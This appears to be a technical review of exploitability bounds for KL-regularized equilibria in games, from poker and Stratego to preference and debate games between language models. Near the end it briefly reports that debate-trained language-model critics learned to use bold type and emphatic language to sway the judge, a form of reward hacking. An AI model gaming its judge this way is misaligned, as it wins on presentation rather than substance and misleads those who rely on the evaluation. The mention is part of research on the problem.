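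Results for games with a fixed number of rounds H are similar. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) considers three or more players who interact in pairs. The penalty adds at most τH log A to what any one player can gain by deviating, where A is the largest number of actions. Setting τ = ε/(2H log A) limits this addition to half the permitted error ε. The number of steps is then of order H³/ε for a fixed number of players, the same dependence on H and ε as in the two-player case. In ten random games with five rounds, lower values of τ led to smaller final gaps but took more steps, roughly in inverse proportion to the gap.

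### When the policy comes from past data

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* adds the problem of learning from n recorded games, with a reference that need not be uniform. If α is the smallest positive probability that a reference gives to any action, each round's penalty can reach τ log(1/α), which takes the place of τ log A. The paper's bound on the learned policy's duality gap is proportional to

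(H⁵/τ + H⁹/τ³)/n

with further factors for how well the data cover the game and how many candidate value functions the algorithm considers. The gap in this theorem includes the penalties. For the gap in the original game, one has to add up to 2τH log(1/α), provided that the references include the best responses.

The theorem also has a condition that almost nothing satisfies. In terms of τ, it rearranges to

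1/τ + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²)

A reference that ever randomizes between two actions has α of at most ½, so log(1/α) is at least 0.69. The right side of the condition is at most 0.25, even for a single round. The condition can therefore hold only if both references are deterministic, in which case any departure from them incurs an infinite penalty and there is nothing to learn. The exponents 5 and 9 are not evidence of how exploitable regularized policies are in practice.

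A separate result in the same paper, on how fast self-play solves each round's regularized game, does not have this condition. After T steps, the KL divergence between the exact solution and the current policy is at most

36·H²·(1/τ + log(1/α))²/(T + 1)

The bound depends on the smallest reference probability only through its logarithm, but its constants are large. With ten rounds, τ = 0.1 and α = 10⁻⁶, it takes about 200 million steps to guarantee a divergence of 0.01 nats.

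### Plans, sequence forms and move-by-move policies

A neural network that plays a game usually represents a move-by-move policy, also called a behavioral strategy, which maps what the player knows to probabilities for the next action. With perfect recall, every mixture of plans has a move-by-move policy that plays the same way, so a bound on an equilibrium's exploitability holds in either form. The bound does not guarantee that training finds the equilibrium. The payoff is linear in the sequence form, but as a function of a move-by-move policy it contains products of a player's successive move probabilities, so the standard convergence proofs do not apply.

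The strongest guarantees for game trees apply to sequence forms. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues repeatedly halve the temperature and show that the duality gap of the latest strategies falls roughly as 1/t after t steps. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for players who see only their own results and extends it to trees, also through the sequence form. Kubicek and colleagues state that their theorems cover plans and sequence forms, although programs trained with move-by-move versions of these methods play Stratego very well.

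Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past strategies approaches equilibrium. These include most versions of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard algorithm for poker. Guarantees for the latest strategy matter because strategies stored as neural networks are hard to average. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that large poker games take at least 100,000 iterations, too many to store a network from each.

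Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar were the first to prove that a policy-gradient method with move-by-move policies approaches the regularized equilibrium in games with hidden information. The method learns from sampled games and uses the penalty weighted by both players' reach. At least one of the first T policies is within about 1/√T of the equilibrium, measured by a divergence such as KL. The theorem does not identify which one, so they suggest computing exploitability at regular intervals, which is impractical in games too large to solve. The theorem also requires some forced exploration and a lower learning rate for early moves than for late ones, although a single learning rate worked well in their experiments.

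*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves a similar 1/√T guarantee for versions of CFR by analyzing them move by move. These methods add no penalty, so they have no error from τ, but the proof assumes a Nash equilibrium that reaches every information set with positive probability. Many games have no such equilibrium, because good players never enter some situations.

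Another approach keeps the temperature fixed and updates the reference policy. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and Canonne (2025) solve the regularized game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. They prove that every round brings the policy closer to a Nash equilibrium and that the process eventually reaches one. The proof assumes that each round is solved exactly, but their practical version uses ordinary policy gradients and only approximates each solution.

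Kubicek and colleagues write that regularized policy-gradient methods converge to a Nash equilibrium if the reference slowly follows the policy or the temperature falls, and that a recent proof extends this to move-by-move policies. *NashDreamer* (2026), however, says that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent, one of these methods, when either the reference or the temperature changes. Both can be true if the proofs cover only other methods in the family. With a fixed uniform reference and a fixed temperature, as in the *NashDreamer* experiments, magnetic mirror descent approaches a QRE, so its exploitability usually levels off above zero.

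Markov games avoid much of this difficulty because both players see the state, and the guarantees of Cen and colleagues and of Ma already apply to policies that choose separately at each state. In Ma's setting, however, players must know the full rules of the game and see each other's current policies. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies the harder case in which players see only the payoffs of the actions they take. The proofs for move-by-move policies generally assume that the probabilities at each information set or state can be adjusted separately, but changing a neural network's weights alters its behavior in many situations at once.

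## Exploitability measured exactly in small games

In a small game, a program can compute the exact best response to a trained policy and so measure the policy's exploitability, even where no convergence proof applies. The measured value combines the bias of the regularized equilibrium with training error, which is the failure to reach that equilibrium. As the temperature τ falls, the bias shrinks but the training error tends to grow.

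### How a program finds the best response

Kuhn poker is the smallest game in these experiments. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 checks or bets a chip. After a bet, player 2 calls or folds. After a check, player 2 may bet, and if so, player 1 calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The game has 12 information sets with two actions at each.

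To find player 1's best response, the program fixes player 2's policy and works backwards from the end of the game. At each information set, it weights each node by the probability that chance and player 2's actions lead to it, then keeps the action with the highest average payoff. For example, if player 1 checks a queen and faces a bet from an opponent who bets 29% of jacks and 80% of kings, the opponent has the king about 73% of the time. Calling loses 0.94 chips on average and folding loses 1, so the best response is to call. Repeating the calculation for player 2 gives the duality gap.

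Measuring exploitability exactly requires a calculation over the whole game tree. Sokota and colleagues could do this for Kuhn poker, which has 54 positions (counting finished games but not card deals), and for Leduc poker, which uses six cards and two betting rounds and has 9,300 positions by the same count. They couldn't do it for abrupt dark hex on a 3×3 board, where players try to connect opposite sides without seeing each other's stones and lose a turn if they choose an occupied cell.

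In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) extended exact measurement to that game and four others of similar size. Abrupt dark hex has 29 billion states but only 27 million information sets. Their program stores strategies in the sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree, and generates the payoff matrix piece by piece instead of keeping it in memory. Computing a best response takes 47 seconds. OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games, ran out of memory on the same 256 GB machine.

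This approach still needs the policy's probabilities at every information set. Yu and colleagues count at least 1.3 × 10²⁰ information sets in a simplified version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. One pass over them at a billion per second would take about 4,000 years.

### The bias in Kuhn poker

Sokota and colleagues tested the move-by-move version of their method, magnetic mirror descent, with exact payoffs. It approached the agent quantal response equilibrium in every game and at every temperature they tested. In this equilibrium, each player chooses actions at every information set by a softmax over the actions' expected payoffs. These payoffs don't include penalties at later moves, so this is not quite the equilibrium of the averaged penalty in the previous section.

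A player's gain from switching to a best response is the sum of the gains at the information sets that the best response reaches, weighted by the probability of reaching them. At each information set, a softmax over A actions loses at most τ log A. In Kuhn poker, player 1 moves at most twice and player 2 once, with two actions to choose from each time, so the duality gap is at most 3τ log 2, or about 2.08τ.

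Solving the softmax equations for Kuhn poker with uniform references shows how loose this is:

| τ | Duality gap in chips | General bound | Bound divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.08 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.087 | 0.42 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.21 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.021 | 8 |

Uniform play has a gap of 0.92, so even τ = 1 removes almost two thirds of it. The bound is loose largely because it allows a loss of 0.69τ per move, while a softmax player choosing between two actions can lose at most 0.28τ. Using 0.28τ instead lowers the bound to 0.84τ, about twice the actual gap at τ = 0.2.

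The gap falls faster than τ at first. At τ = 0.1, player 1 still bets the queen 14% of the time, although checking is better. This mistake disappears exponentially as τ falls. The remaining error comes from the bluffs and calls that players have to randomize. It is linear in τ, and the gap approaches 0.25τ.

For larger games, the bound depends on the number of moves and the number of legal actions at each. In phantom tic-tac-toe, a player can't see the opponent's marks but never tries the same square twice, so one player's penalty over a whole game is at most log(9 × 8 × … × 1), or 12.8 nats.

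| Game | Information sets | Bound on the duality gap | Largest gap the payoffs allow | Bound is vacuous from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 2.1τ | 4 | τ = 1.9 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 6.4τ | 26 | τ = 4.1 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6 million | 25.6τ | 2 | τ = 0.08 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3×3 | 27 million | 25.6τ | 2 | τ = 0.08 |

Sokota and colleagues give one figure for Leduc that allows a rough comparison between the bound and measured exploitability. Magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier regularized method needed 200,000. Their annealed version lowers the temperature during training, setting τ to 5/√t at iteration t, so τ was still at least 0.16. The bound on the gap at that temperature is 1.0. If the annealed version produced this result and 0.08 is half the gap, as is usual in OpenSpiel, the bound is at least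 six times the measured gap.

### Training error when payoffs are exact

If players know the exact expected payoff of every action, they can make training error as small as they like, but this takes longer at a lower temperature τ. For matrix games and sequence forms, Sokota and colleagues prove that each step of magnetic mirror descent divides the KL divergence between the regularized equilibrium and the current strategies by at least 1 + ητ, where η is the step size. The proof requires η to be at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. With payoffs up to 1 and the largest permitted step, cutting the divergence to a tenth takes at most 59 steps at τ = 0.2, 231 at τ = 0.1 and 23,000 at τ = 0.01.

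A policy trained at a low temperature can therefore be more exploitable than one trained at a higher temperature early in training, but less exploitable later. If training stops early, differences in final exploitability across temperatures partly reflect how quickly each policy converges.

Sokota and colleagues checked the convergence rate on four matrix games taken from positions in a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy, with up to 50 actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The strategies approached the regularized equilibrium exponentially fast, and faster at higher temperatures. The same happened in four games with several moves: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a small version of liar's dice, and dark hex on a 2×2 board. These updates use no random samples, so one run per setting is enough. The move-by-move version has no proven convergence rate, and its distance from equilibrium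 sometimes rose before falling, but over long periods it also shrank roughly exponentially.

With exact payoffs, either lowering the temperature τ or letting the reference slowly follow the current policy brought play toward a Nash equilibrium. The moving reference was sometimes much faster, even with τ held at 1. With a fixed uniform reference, τ = 1 leaves a gap of 0.34 in Kuhn poker. Temperature is therefore a poor predictor of final exploitability unless the reference stays fixed.

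### Training error when payoffs are noisy

Programs that learn from sampled games see only noisy estimates of each action's payoff. A simple model shows why this matters more at low temperatures. Near the equilibrium, suppose each update removes a fraction ητ of the remaining error and adds random noise of size ηs, where s measures the noise in the payoff estimates. The two effects balance when the mean squared error is about

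ηs²/(2τ)

With a fixed step size η, halving the temperature τ doubles this quantity. If the bias is proportional to τ and the noise adds an error proportional to √(η/τ), total exploitability is U-shaped in τ. The best temperature is then proportional to the cube root of the step size, so halving the best temperature would require a step size one eighth as large.

Yu and colleagues found such a U-shape in Kuhn and Leduc poker. They trained three methods at a range of regularization strengths, with five random seeds, and measured exploitability exactly. Very weak regularization left training unstable, and very strong regularization also gave worse results. A strength of 0.2 worked well for all three methods in both games.

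At high temperatures, the curve shows equilibrium bias only for magnetic mirror descent, which kept a fixed uniform reference. The other two methods, NashPG and Regularized Nash Dynamics, repeatedly replace the reference with the current policy. Strong regularization makes them improve less each round, so they were still far from equilibrium when training ended. With more rounds at the same τ, their error could keep falling, while the error of magnetic mirror descent would level off.

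Yu and colleagues also tested whether lowering the regularization strength during training would remove the bias. In Kuhn poker, they reduced it linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001, with four runs per setting. Exploitability fell at first, then rose and diverged as the strength became small. In the simple noise model, lowering the strength from 0.2 to 0.001 with fixed steps multiplies the mean squared error by 200 and the typical error by 14.

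They then lowered the learning rate to zero along with the temperature. Training was slower, and exploitability still rose towards the end. Neither the noise model nor the step-size condition explains this, because the ratio of learning rate to temperature never exceeded its starting value. The cause may be that the practical algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), reuses each batch of games for several updates and rescales the gradients.

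Other annealing schedules may do better. When Sokota and colleagues annealed with exact payoffs in Kuhn poker, they set the temperature τ equal to the step size. With sampled payoffs, they set τ to 500 times the step size, starting at 50 and lowering it in proportion to 1/√t, so τ reaches 0.1 only after 250,000 iterations. Over 30 runs per game, the sampled version generally did worse than a sampling version of counterfactual regret minimization.

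### Which strengths work best in larger games

Rudolph and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 7,000 training runs across five games and seven algorithms. The games were phantom tic-tac-toe and 3×3 dark hex, each in a standard and an abrupt version, and liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 random configurations with three seeds each, then retrained the best five with ten new seeds each. Each run lasted 10 million steps.

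The experiments tested the three general-purpose policy-gradient methods with entropy coefficients from 0.006 to 0.4. Average exploitability was lowest between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular reinforcement-learning libraries set the default coefficient between 0 and 0.01, which may help explain why these methods had done poorly as baselines in earlier papers. With stronger regularization, the methods matched or beat the algorithms designed for games with hidden information.

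The PPO implementation divides each action's estimated advantage, meaning how much better the action did than expected, by the standard deviation of advantages in the batch. In payoff units, a coefficient c therefore acts like a temperature τ equal to c times that standard deviation, which changes during training. In games where players win or lose 1, the standard deviation is normally at most about 1, so τ is at most about c. The best range of coefficients, 0.05 to 0.2, then covers temperatures at which the general bound for the board games is weak or vacuous.

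The best range also reflects the length of training. Preliminary tests suggested that exploitability was still falling after 10 million steps, so some training error remained, and longer runs might favor lower coefficients. Rudolph and colleagues tested each coefficient in roughly 320 tuning runs that also varied the learning rate, batch size and other settings. The average trend is therefore fairly reliable, but it does not separate bias from training error.

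Some runs retained much more error than a tabular solver, which adjusts every information set separately. After 512 iterations, such a solver had an exploitability of 0.0004 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.001 in abrupt dark hex. Trained opponents could exploit Rudolph and colleagues' reproduction of the neural-network version of magnetic mirror descent by about 0.14 and 0.20 in those games, so its true exploitability is at least about that high. Sokota and colleagues' original training schedule ended at a coefficient of 0.05, for which the bound on half the gap is 0.64. A policy can therefore satisfy the bound and still be hundreds of times more exploitable than the solver's.

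Games differ in how much each player can be exploited, and averaging across them hides this. In standard 3×3 dark hex, player 1 has a strategy that always wins, so player 2's exploitability is zero whatever it does. The whole duality gap therefore comes from player 1. In the abrupt version, the value of the game is 0.38 and both players can be exploited.

*NashDreamer* tests a method that learns a model of the game and trains on imagined play. It reports exact duality gaps for Leduc, phantom tic-tac-toe and Goofspiel, a bidding game, here with five cards per player. Each experiment used ten seeds and 30,000 gradient steps. Magnetic mirror descent kept a fixed coefficient of 0.2, which biases its target, but it converged faster than Regularized Nash Dynamics in the small games. These experiments show that a biased target can be the better choice for a short run, but they don't show how the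 bias varies with τ because they used only one coefficient.

### What these games leave untested

Players in these games have few actions to choose from, two or three in poker and at most nine in the board games. The best action's surprise under a uniform reference is therefore at most 2.2 nats per move. Low exploitability at a coefficient of 0.2 in these games is little evidence about exploitability in games where the best action may have a surprise of hundreds of nats.

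The fixed-temperature experiments also use uniform references, which are weak players, so they do not test the bounds for references that are hard to exploit or show what happens when a reference omits a good action. NashPG and Regularized Nash Dynamics use trained references but keep replacing them, so their results don't show how exploitable the equilibrium is for any one reference.

Finally, the best-response program takes every payoff from the game's rules. If training uses a faulty model of the game, even an exact equilibrium of that model can be exploitable in the real game. In the Leduc experiments in *NashDreamer*, for example, the learned model with default settings could not identify the players' private cards, and policies trained with it were more exploitable in the real game than policies trained without a model.

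## Exploitability estimated by trained opponents in large games and language models

When a game is too large to compute an exact best response, researchers can freeze the policy they want to test, train an opponent against it, and measure how much the opponent gains. This gain is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, because the best possible opponent would gain at least as much. The theorems give upper bounds only for the exact regularized equilibrium, and the tested policy may not be that equilibrium. If the opponent gains more than a theorem's upper bound, then training did not reach the equilibrium.

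### How a weak attacker misleads

The value of a large game is often unknown, but researchers can still find a lower bound on the duality gap by training one attacker against each player and taking the difference between the two attackers' results. If the game treats both players alike, the value is known and one attacker is enough. Sampling error makes a win rate measured over 1,000 games uncertain by about three percentage points.

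A weak attacker causes a larger error, and a KL penalty can make an attacker weak. Suppose the attacker replaces player 2 and trains against x\* with player 2's own temperature and reference. Its best strategy is then y\*, by the definition of the regularized equilibrium, so the attack finds nothing new however exploitable x\* is. In the earlier million-action game at τ = 0.04, an opponent who always counters A wins 0.24 per round. Penalized attackers would do as follows:

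| Attacker's temperature | How often it counters A | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04% | none |
| 0.02 | 13% | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | almost always | 0.24 |

An attacker trained at half the player's temperature would find an eighth of the true exploitability. An attacker trained without the penalty may also underestimate it, because training may stop before the attacker finds a rare winning action.

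### Retraining during play, from rock-paper-scissors to Battleship

Kubicek and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in small games and win rates in large ones. Their programs retrain a finished policy, called the reference, for a few seconds at each decision. The main experiments use τ = 0.2.

The temperature was varied only in rock-paper-scissors. The starting policies were close to equilibrium but slightly favored one action. The program retrained one player on the assumption that the other would keep its starting policy. The weaker the penalty, the more exploitable the retrained player became.

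This follows from the softmax formula. Suppose the opponent plays paper 34% of the time and the other two actions 33% each, and the retrained player has a uniform reference. Scissors earns 0.01 on average, paper 0 and rock −0.01. At τ = 0.2 the player stays close to uniform, and its exploitability is 0.017. At τ = 0.01 it plays scissors two thirds of the time, and its exploitability is 0.42. At τ = 0.001 it plays scissors almost every time, so an opponent who switches to rock wins nearly every round.

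The temperature has this effect because the reference is already strong. This agrees with the theorems of Kubicek and colleagues on references with a small duality gap. When the reference instead followed the policy during retraining, the player drifted towards the exploitable best response.

The other exact measurements covered Leduc poker, five-card Goofspiel, and Battleship on a 2×2 board with one ship. In each game, Kubicek and colleagues took starting policies from the beginning, middle and end of a training run, and allowed 2, 5 or 10 seconds of retraining per decision. Every method reduced the exploitability of the weakest policies. With the strongest policies in Leduc and Goofspiel, the resolving gadget slightly increased exploitability. This method lets the simulated opponent either enter the current position or leave with a fixed payoff. It should never make a policy more exploitable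 if the program solves each position exactly, so Kubicek and colleagues attribute the increase to short training and noisy estimates.

In the large games, the retraining programs played against starting policies from other training runs. In Battleship on larger boards, the retraining programs won more than 80% of games. If the players take each side equally often, an equilibrium policy should win at least half its games, so the starting policy's exploitability is at least 0.3 in win probability. This bound applies only to the starting policy, and the retraining program could be just as exploitable. Testing it would be slow. At 10 seconds per decision, about 100 hours of play on the 7×7 board produced roughly 1,500 games, far fewer than an attacker usually needs for training.

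Win rates also ranked the methods differently. The resolving gadget reduced exploitability most when the starting policy was weak, but in head-to-head play it often did worse than methods that assume the opponent has followed the starting policy so far. The games were different, so these results don't directly show that the ranking reversed. They are still a reason not to treat a ranking by win rate as a ranking by exploitability, and Kubicek and colleagues call head-to-head play an imperfect proxy.

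The same caution applies to Stratego, where policy-gradient programs with KL penalties first reached expert level and later, with Ataraxos, superhuman level. Ataraxos also adjusts its policy during play, but by only one gradient step per decision. Its results show that a regularized policy can beat very strong opponents, but they don't give an upper limit on its exploitability, because a person who loses to a program may have missed its weakness.

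### Search towards human play

A penalty can also keep a program's play close to that of people. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from neural networks trained to imitate human players and adds search regularized towards the imitation policy. For chess and Go, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play. One of the search's constants acts like a temperature, with larger values keeping play closer to the imitation policy. However, the search implicitly uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from this report's formula.

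The table shows how often the program's top choice matched the human move, with 50 simulated lines per decision. The chess players had ratings of about 1900, and the Go players were professionals.

| Search constant | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Moderate search made the program both better at predicting people and stronger at the game. In matches of 1,000 games per setting, some versions won more than 90% of games against the imitation policy while predicting people better than it did. People also think ahead, so a program that departs a little from the imitation policy can be closer to how people play.

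Jacob and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven-player Diplomacy without messages. At τ = 0.1, their program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. At τ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. Each score came from 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy.

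These scores do not test the exploitability bounds, which concern two-player zero-sum games. The penalty may also improve a program's score by helping it predict opponents that play like people. The search considered at most 30 likely actions per player, sampled from the imitation policy, so lowering τ cannot recover a good action that the sample missed.

For two-player zero-sum games, Jacob and colleagues prove a version of the surprise bound that uses the reference's least likely action. They state it as a limit on each player's exploitability in terms of that player's own temperature, but the proof limits only what the player could gain by switching strategies, which can be much smaller than exploitability. In the heads-or-tails game, suppose player 2 has a very high temperature and plays both sides equally, while player 1 has almost no penalty. Player 1 then always plays tails and has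 nothing to gain by switching, but an opponent who always plays heads would hold player 1 to 0, which is 2/3 below the value of the game.

Jacob and colleagues measured exploitability at several temperatures in Colonel Blotto, where two players each divide 10 coins among three fields and the player who wins more fields wins the game. With a uniform reference, exploitability rose with τ. Against uniform play over the 66 possible divisions, the best response is 4–3–3, which wins 33 times, draws 21 and loses 12. If a win pays 1 and a loss −1, uniform play therefore has an exploitability of 0.32. The regularized strategy's exploitability approaches this value at very high temperatures. The log bound on the duality gap is 8.4τ, so above τ = 0.08 it exceeds the gap of uniform play. The paper gives the payoffs once as −1 to 1 and once as 0 to 1, which leaves its temperature scale uncertain by a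 factor of two.

Lowering the temperature made play less exploitable in Blotto but more exploitable in the rock-paper-scissors experiment. Both results fit the proofs. Uniform play is a weak reference in Blotto, so a strong penalty keeps the players close to a bad strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, staying close to the reference helped because it was nearly unexploitable. Each player makes a single move in these games, and both games are small enough to solve. None of the experiments on Battleship, Stratego, chess, Go or Diplomacy measured how exploitability changes with τ.

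### Preference games between language-model answers

In the preference game that Munos and colleagues introduced, two language-model policies answer the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a person prefers the first player's answer. Swapping the players changes a payoff p to 1 − p, so the game's value is ½, and both players have the same equilibrium policy if they share a reference policy. A policy's exploitability is the best opponent's win rate against it minus ½, and the duality gap is twice that.

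Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. A preference model with 3 billion parameters supplied the payoffs, and a smaller model, fine-tuned on example summaries, was both the starting point and the reference. Munos and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.005, 0.008, 0.01 and 0.02 and chose 0.008 for the published comparisons. Their main method, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference.

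A trained attacker can fail to find the strongest attack, as one policy from Munos and colleagues shows. It trained only against the reference, as an attacker would to estimate the reference's exploitability. It reached 93.3% against the reference on the regularized preference score, which it was trained to maximize. A Nash-MD policy reached 98.6% with the same number of training steps, although it trained mostly against a different opponent. Munos and colleagues suggest that the attacker overfitted to the preference model and the reference. Overfitting would explain a poor score with a new judge but not a lower score on the attacker's own objective, so the attacker probably hadn't finished learning.

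They also compared all 14 policies in pairs, with a much larger model, PaLM 2, as the judge. Each comparison used 2,000 samples, for a margin of about 0.02. The strongest rival in the comparison sets a lower limit on each policy's exploitability under PaLM 2's preferences:

| Policy | Strongest rival's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 99.0% | 0.49 |
| Trained only against the reference | 85.2% | 0.35 |
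| Trained on a reward model | 59.8% | 0.10 |
| Self-play | 59.2% | 0.09 |
| Nash-MD with 12.5% weight on the reference | below 50% | 0 |

The zero in the last row means only that none of the 13 rivals beat this policy. Twelve of the 14 policies were trained at τ = 0.008 with the same reference, so most of the rivals resemble the penalized attackers that find no exploit in the million-action game. PaLM 2's preferences also differ from the payoffs used in training, so even an exact equilibrium of the training game could lose when PaLM 2 is the judge.

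The regularized scores allow a different check, because no opponent can score above 50% against the exact regularized equilibrium once the penalties are counted. The self-play policy lost to Nash-MD by 54.7% to 45.3%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it had probably not reached the equilibrium. The Nash-MD policy in the last row passed this check against all 13 rivals.

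After T exact steps of Nash-MD, the convergence theorem bounds the KL divergence between the regularized equilibrium and the current policy by 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At this temperature, τ = 0.008, the bound after 10,000 steps is 12.5 nats, which permits almost any difference in behavior. The theorem also doesn't cover the approximate gradient steps that the practical algorithm uses.

The upper limits on exploitability have a similar problem. The surprise bound limits an equilibrium policy's exploitability to τ times the surprise of its best response. At τ = 0.008, the bound is below ½, the largest possible exploitability, only if the surprise is under 62.5 nats. If each token carries two nats, a summary exceeds that after 31 tokens, so the reported win rates cannot test the bound when the best response is much longer than 31 tokens.

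### Small regularized gaps and what they leave out

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, state guarantees for both the regularized and the original preference game. Their method first takes a trial step, then computes the preferences against the trial policy and uses them for the real step. With exact preferences, the policy approaches the regularized equilibrium exponentially fast. For a uniform reference over n responses, they prove

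original gap ≤ regularized gap + 2τ log n

The last term equals the log bound for a game in which both players have n actions. To guarantee a gap of at most ε in the original game, Zhou and colleagues set τ = ε/(4 log n) and train until the regularized gap is below ε/2.

As the number of responses n grows, the number of steps the proof requires grows much faster than the bias. The step size can be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), so a gap of 0.1 requires about 26,000 steps with 10 responses and 44 billion with a million. Most of this growth comes from one loose inequality, which uses the largest row sum of the preference matrix. That sum can be as large as n, but the proof could use the largest single entry instead, which is at most 1. With that change, the requirement falls to about 2,500 steps for 10 responses and 21,000 for a million.

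Noise in the preference estimates leaves an error that further training does not remove. In the guarantee for the regularized gap, this error grows up to fourfold when τ halves. This is consistent with small poker games, where low temperatures reduce the bias but make training less stable.

The simulations used random preferences among 10 responses. With exact updates, EGPO converged exponentially, and its advantage over other methods was largest at τ = 0.01, the hardest case. The gradient-based version of Nash-MD converged only at higher temperatures. The published curves show the regularized gap, which is zero at the regularized equilibrium however exploitable that equilibrium is in the original game. If the reference gives its least likely response a probability of 1%, a regularized gap of one millionth at τ = 0.01 is still compatible with a gap of 0.09 in the original game.

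Proximal-point methods such as NashPG are designed to remove this bias by updating the reference instead of lowering τ. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of guarantees includes a version for language models, magnetic preference optimization (MPO). MPO's latest policy eventually approaches an equilibrium of the original game, but there is no stated limit on how long this takes.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about safety. A second Gemma model served as the judge and defined the true preferences. They ran each method for 10 epochs, kept the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference, and compared these in pairs. The best EGPO checkpoint won 77.4% against the reference, so the reference's exploitability is at least 0.27. No checkpoint from another method won more than 49.4% against either EGPO checkpoint, so the lower bound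 on EGPO's exploitability is again zero.

These results also show why a win rate against one common opponent is a poor substitute for exploitability. MPO's better checkpoint won 71.9% against the reference, less than Nash-MD's 72.9%, but MPO beat Nash-MD 52.7% to 47.3% when the two met. Win rates against the reference also don't measure how well a new opponent would do against either model.

The guarantee for the original game doesn't apply to these models, because the reference is a fine-tuned model, not a uniform distribution over responses. The sampling is also approximate, because the experiments draw pairs of responses from the current model with extra randomness, while the theory draws them uniformly. A direct test would train new opponents, with little or no penalty, against finished policies trained at several temperatures τ. In the language-model experiments, both teams instead compared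 finished policies with one another, so the win rates don't show how exploitability depends on τ.

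## What the bounds say about debates between language models

In a debate, an action is a whole text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini models to debate. The loosest limit they settled on allows a critic at most 150 words in one turn. That is about 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The temperature τ that guarantees a small error for this critic then varies by a factor of 250, depending on which texts count as separate actions.

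### The arithmetic of one critique

With 100,000 choices for each of 200 tokens, the critic has 100,000²⁰⁰ possible texts, and the natural log of that number is about 2,300. Under a uniform reference, the log bound therefore limits the critic's gain from deviating from the regularized equilibrium to about 2,300τ. Keeping this limit to 0.1 requires a τ of about 0.00004. In the worst game, the critic gains 2,294τ, which is almost as large as the bound.

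Debaters start from trained language models, not from a uniform reference, which would produce gibberish. These models give each token a probability that depends on the text so far, and the surprise of a text is the sum of the surprises of its tokens. If the best critique is 200 tokens long and has a surprise of 1 nat per token, its total surprise is 200 nats, and the surprise bound requires a τ of 0.0005.

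One nat per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%, is an assumed round number. At 2 nats per token, τ would have to be 0.00025. Anyone with access to the reference model could measure the surprise of real critiques by adding up their log-probabilities. An average over the model's own writing may underestimate the surprise of the best critique, which the model might hardly ever write.

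The surprise bound still depends on the probability of one exact wording. Suppose we instead count every critique that is about as good as the best, and these make up one in 10,000 samples from the reference. The near-best-response mass is then 1/10,000, and its negative log is 9.2 nats, so a τ of about 0.01 is enough.

| What counts as one action | Nats | τ for a gain of at most 0.1 | Bound is vacuous from |
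|---|---|---|---|
| Every string, uniform reference | 2,300 | 0.00004 | τ = 0.0004 |
| One exact text at 1 nat per token | 200 | 0.0005 | τ = 0.005 |
| All near-best texts together, 1 in 10,000 samples | 9.2 | 0.01 | τ = 0.11 |

At τ = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues chose for their summaries, the three bounds are 18, 1.6 and 0.07, and only the last is informative. Each covers only one turn by one player. A bound on the duality gap must also include the opponent's nats and those from every further turn, even with a penalty that averages over play.

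### Pooling texts with the same effect

Suppose that all the texts in a set C earn the critic the same payoff u. Adding up the softmax formula over the set gives

x\*(C) = ρ(C) · exp(u/τ) / Z

This is the formula for a single action with reference probability ρ(C). The whole set therefore behaves as one action in the regularized equilibrium, and counting its members separately only loosens the bound. Pooling texts is straightforward for the last speaker, because only the judge reads what that speaker writes. In earlier turns, the opponent still has to reply and may react to the wording, so texts can be pooled only if they earn the same payoff against those replies.

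Going from 200 nats to 9.2 takes about 10⁸³ equally likely wordings. That is an average of only 2.6 interchangeable choices per token, but about 95% of the surprise has to come from wording that makes no difference to the judge. Real judges can be more sensitive to wording. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to use bold type and emphatic language, so a judge may not treat the same argument in plain type as interchangeable.

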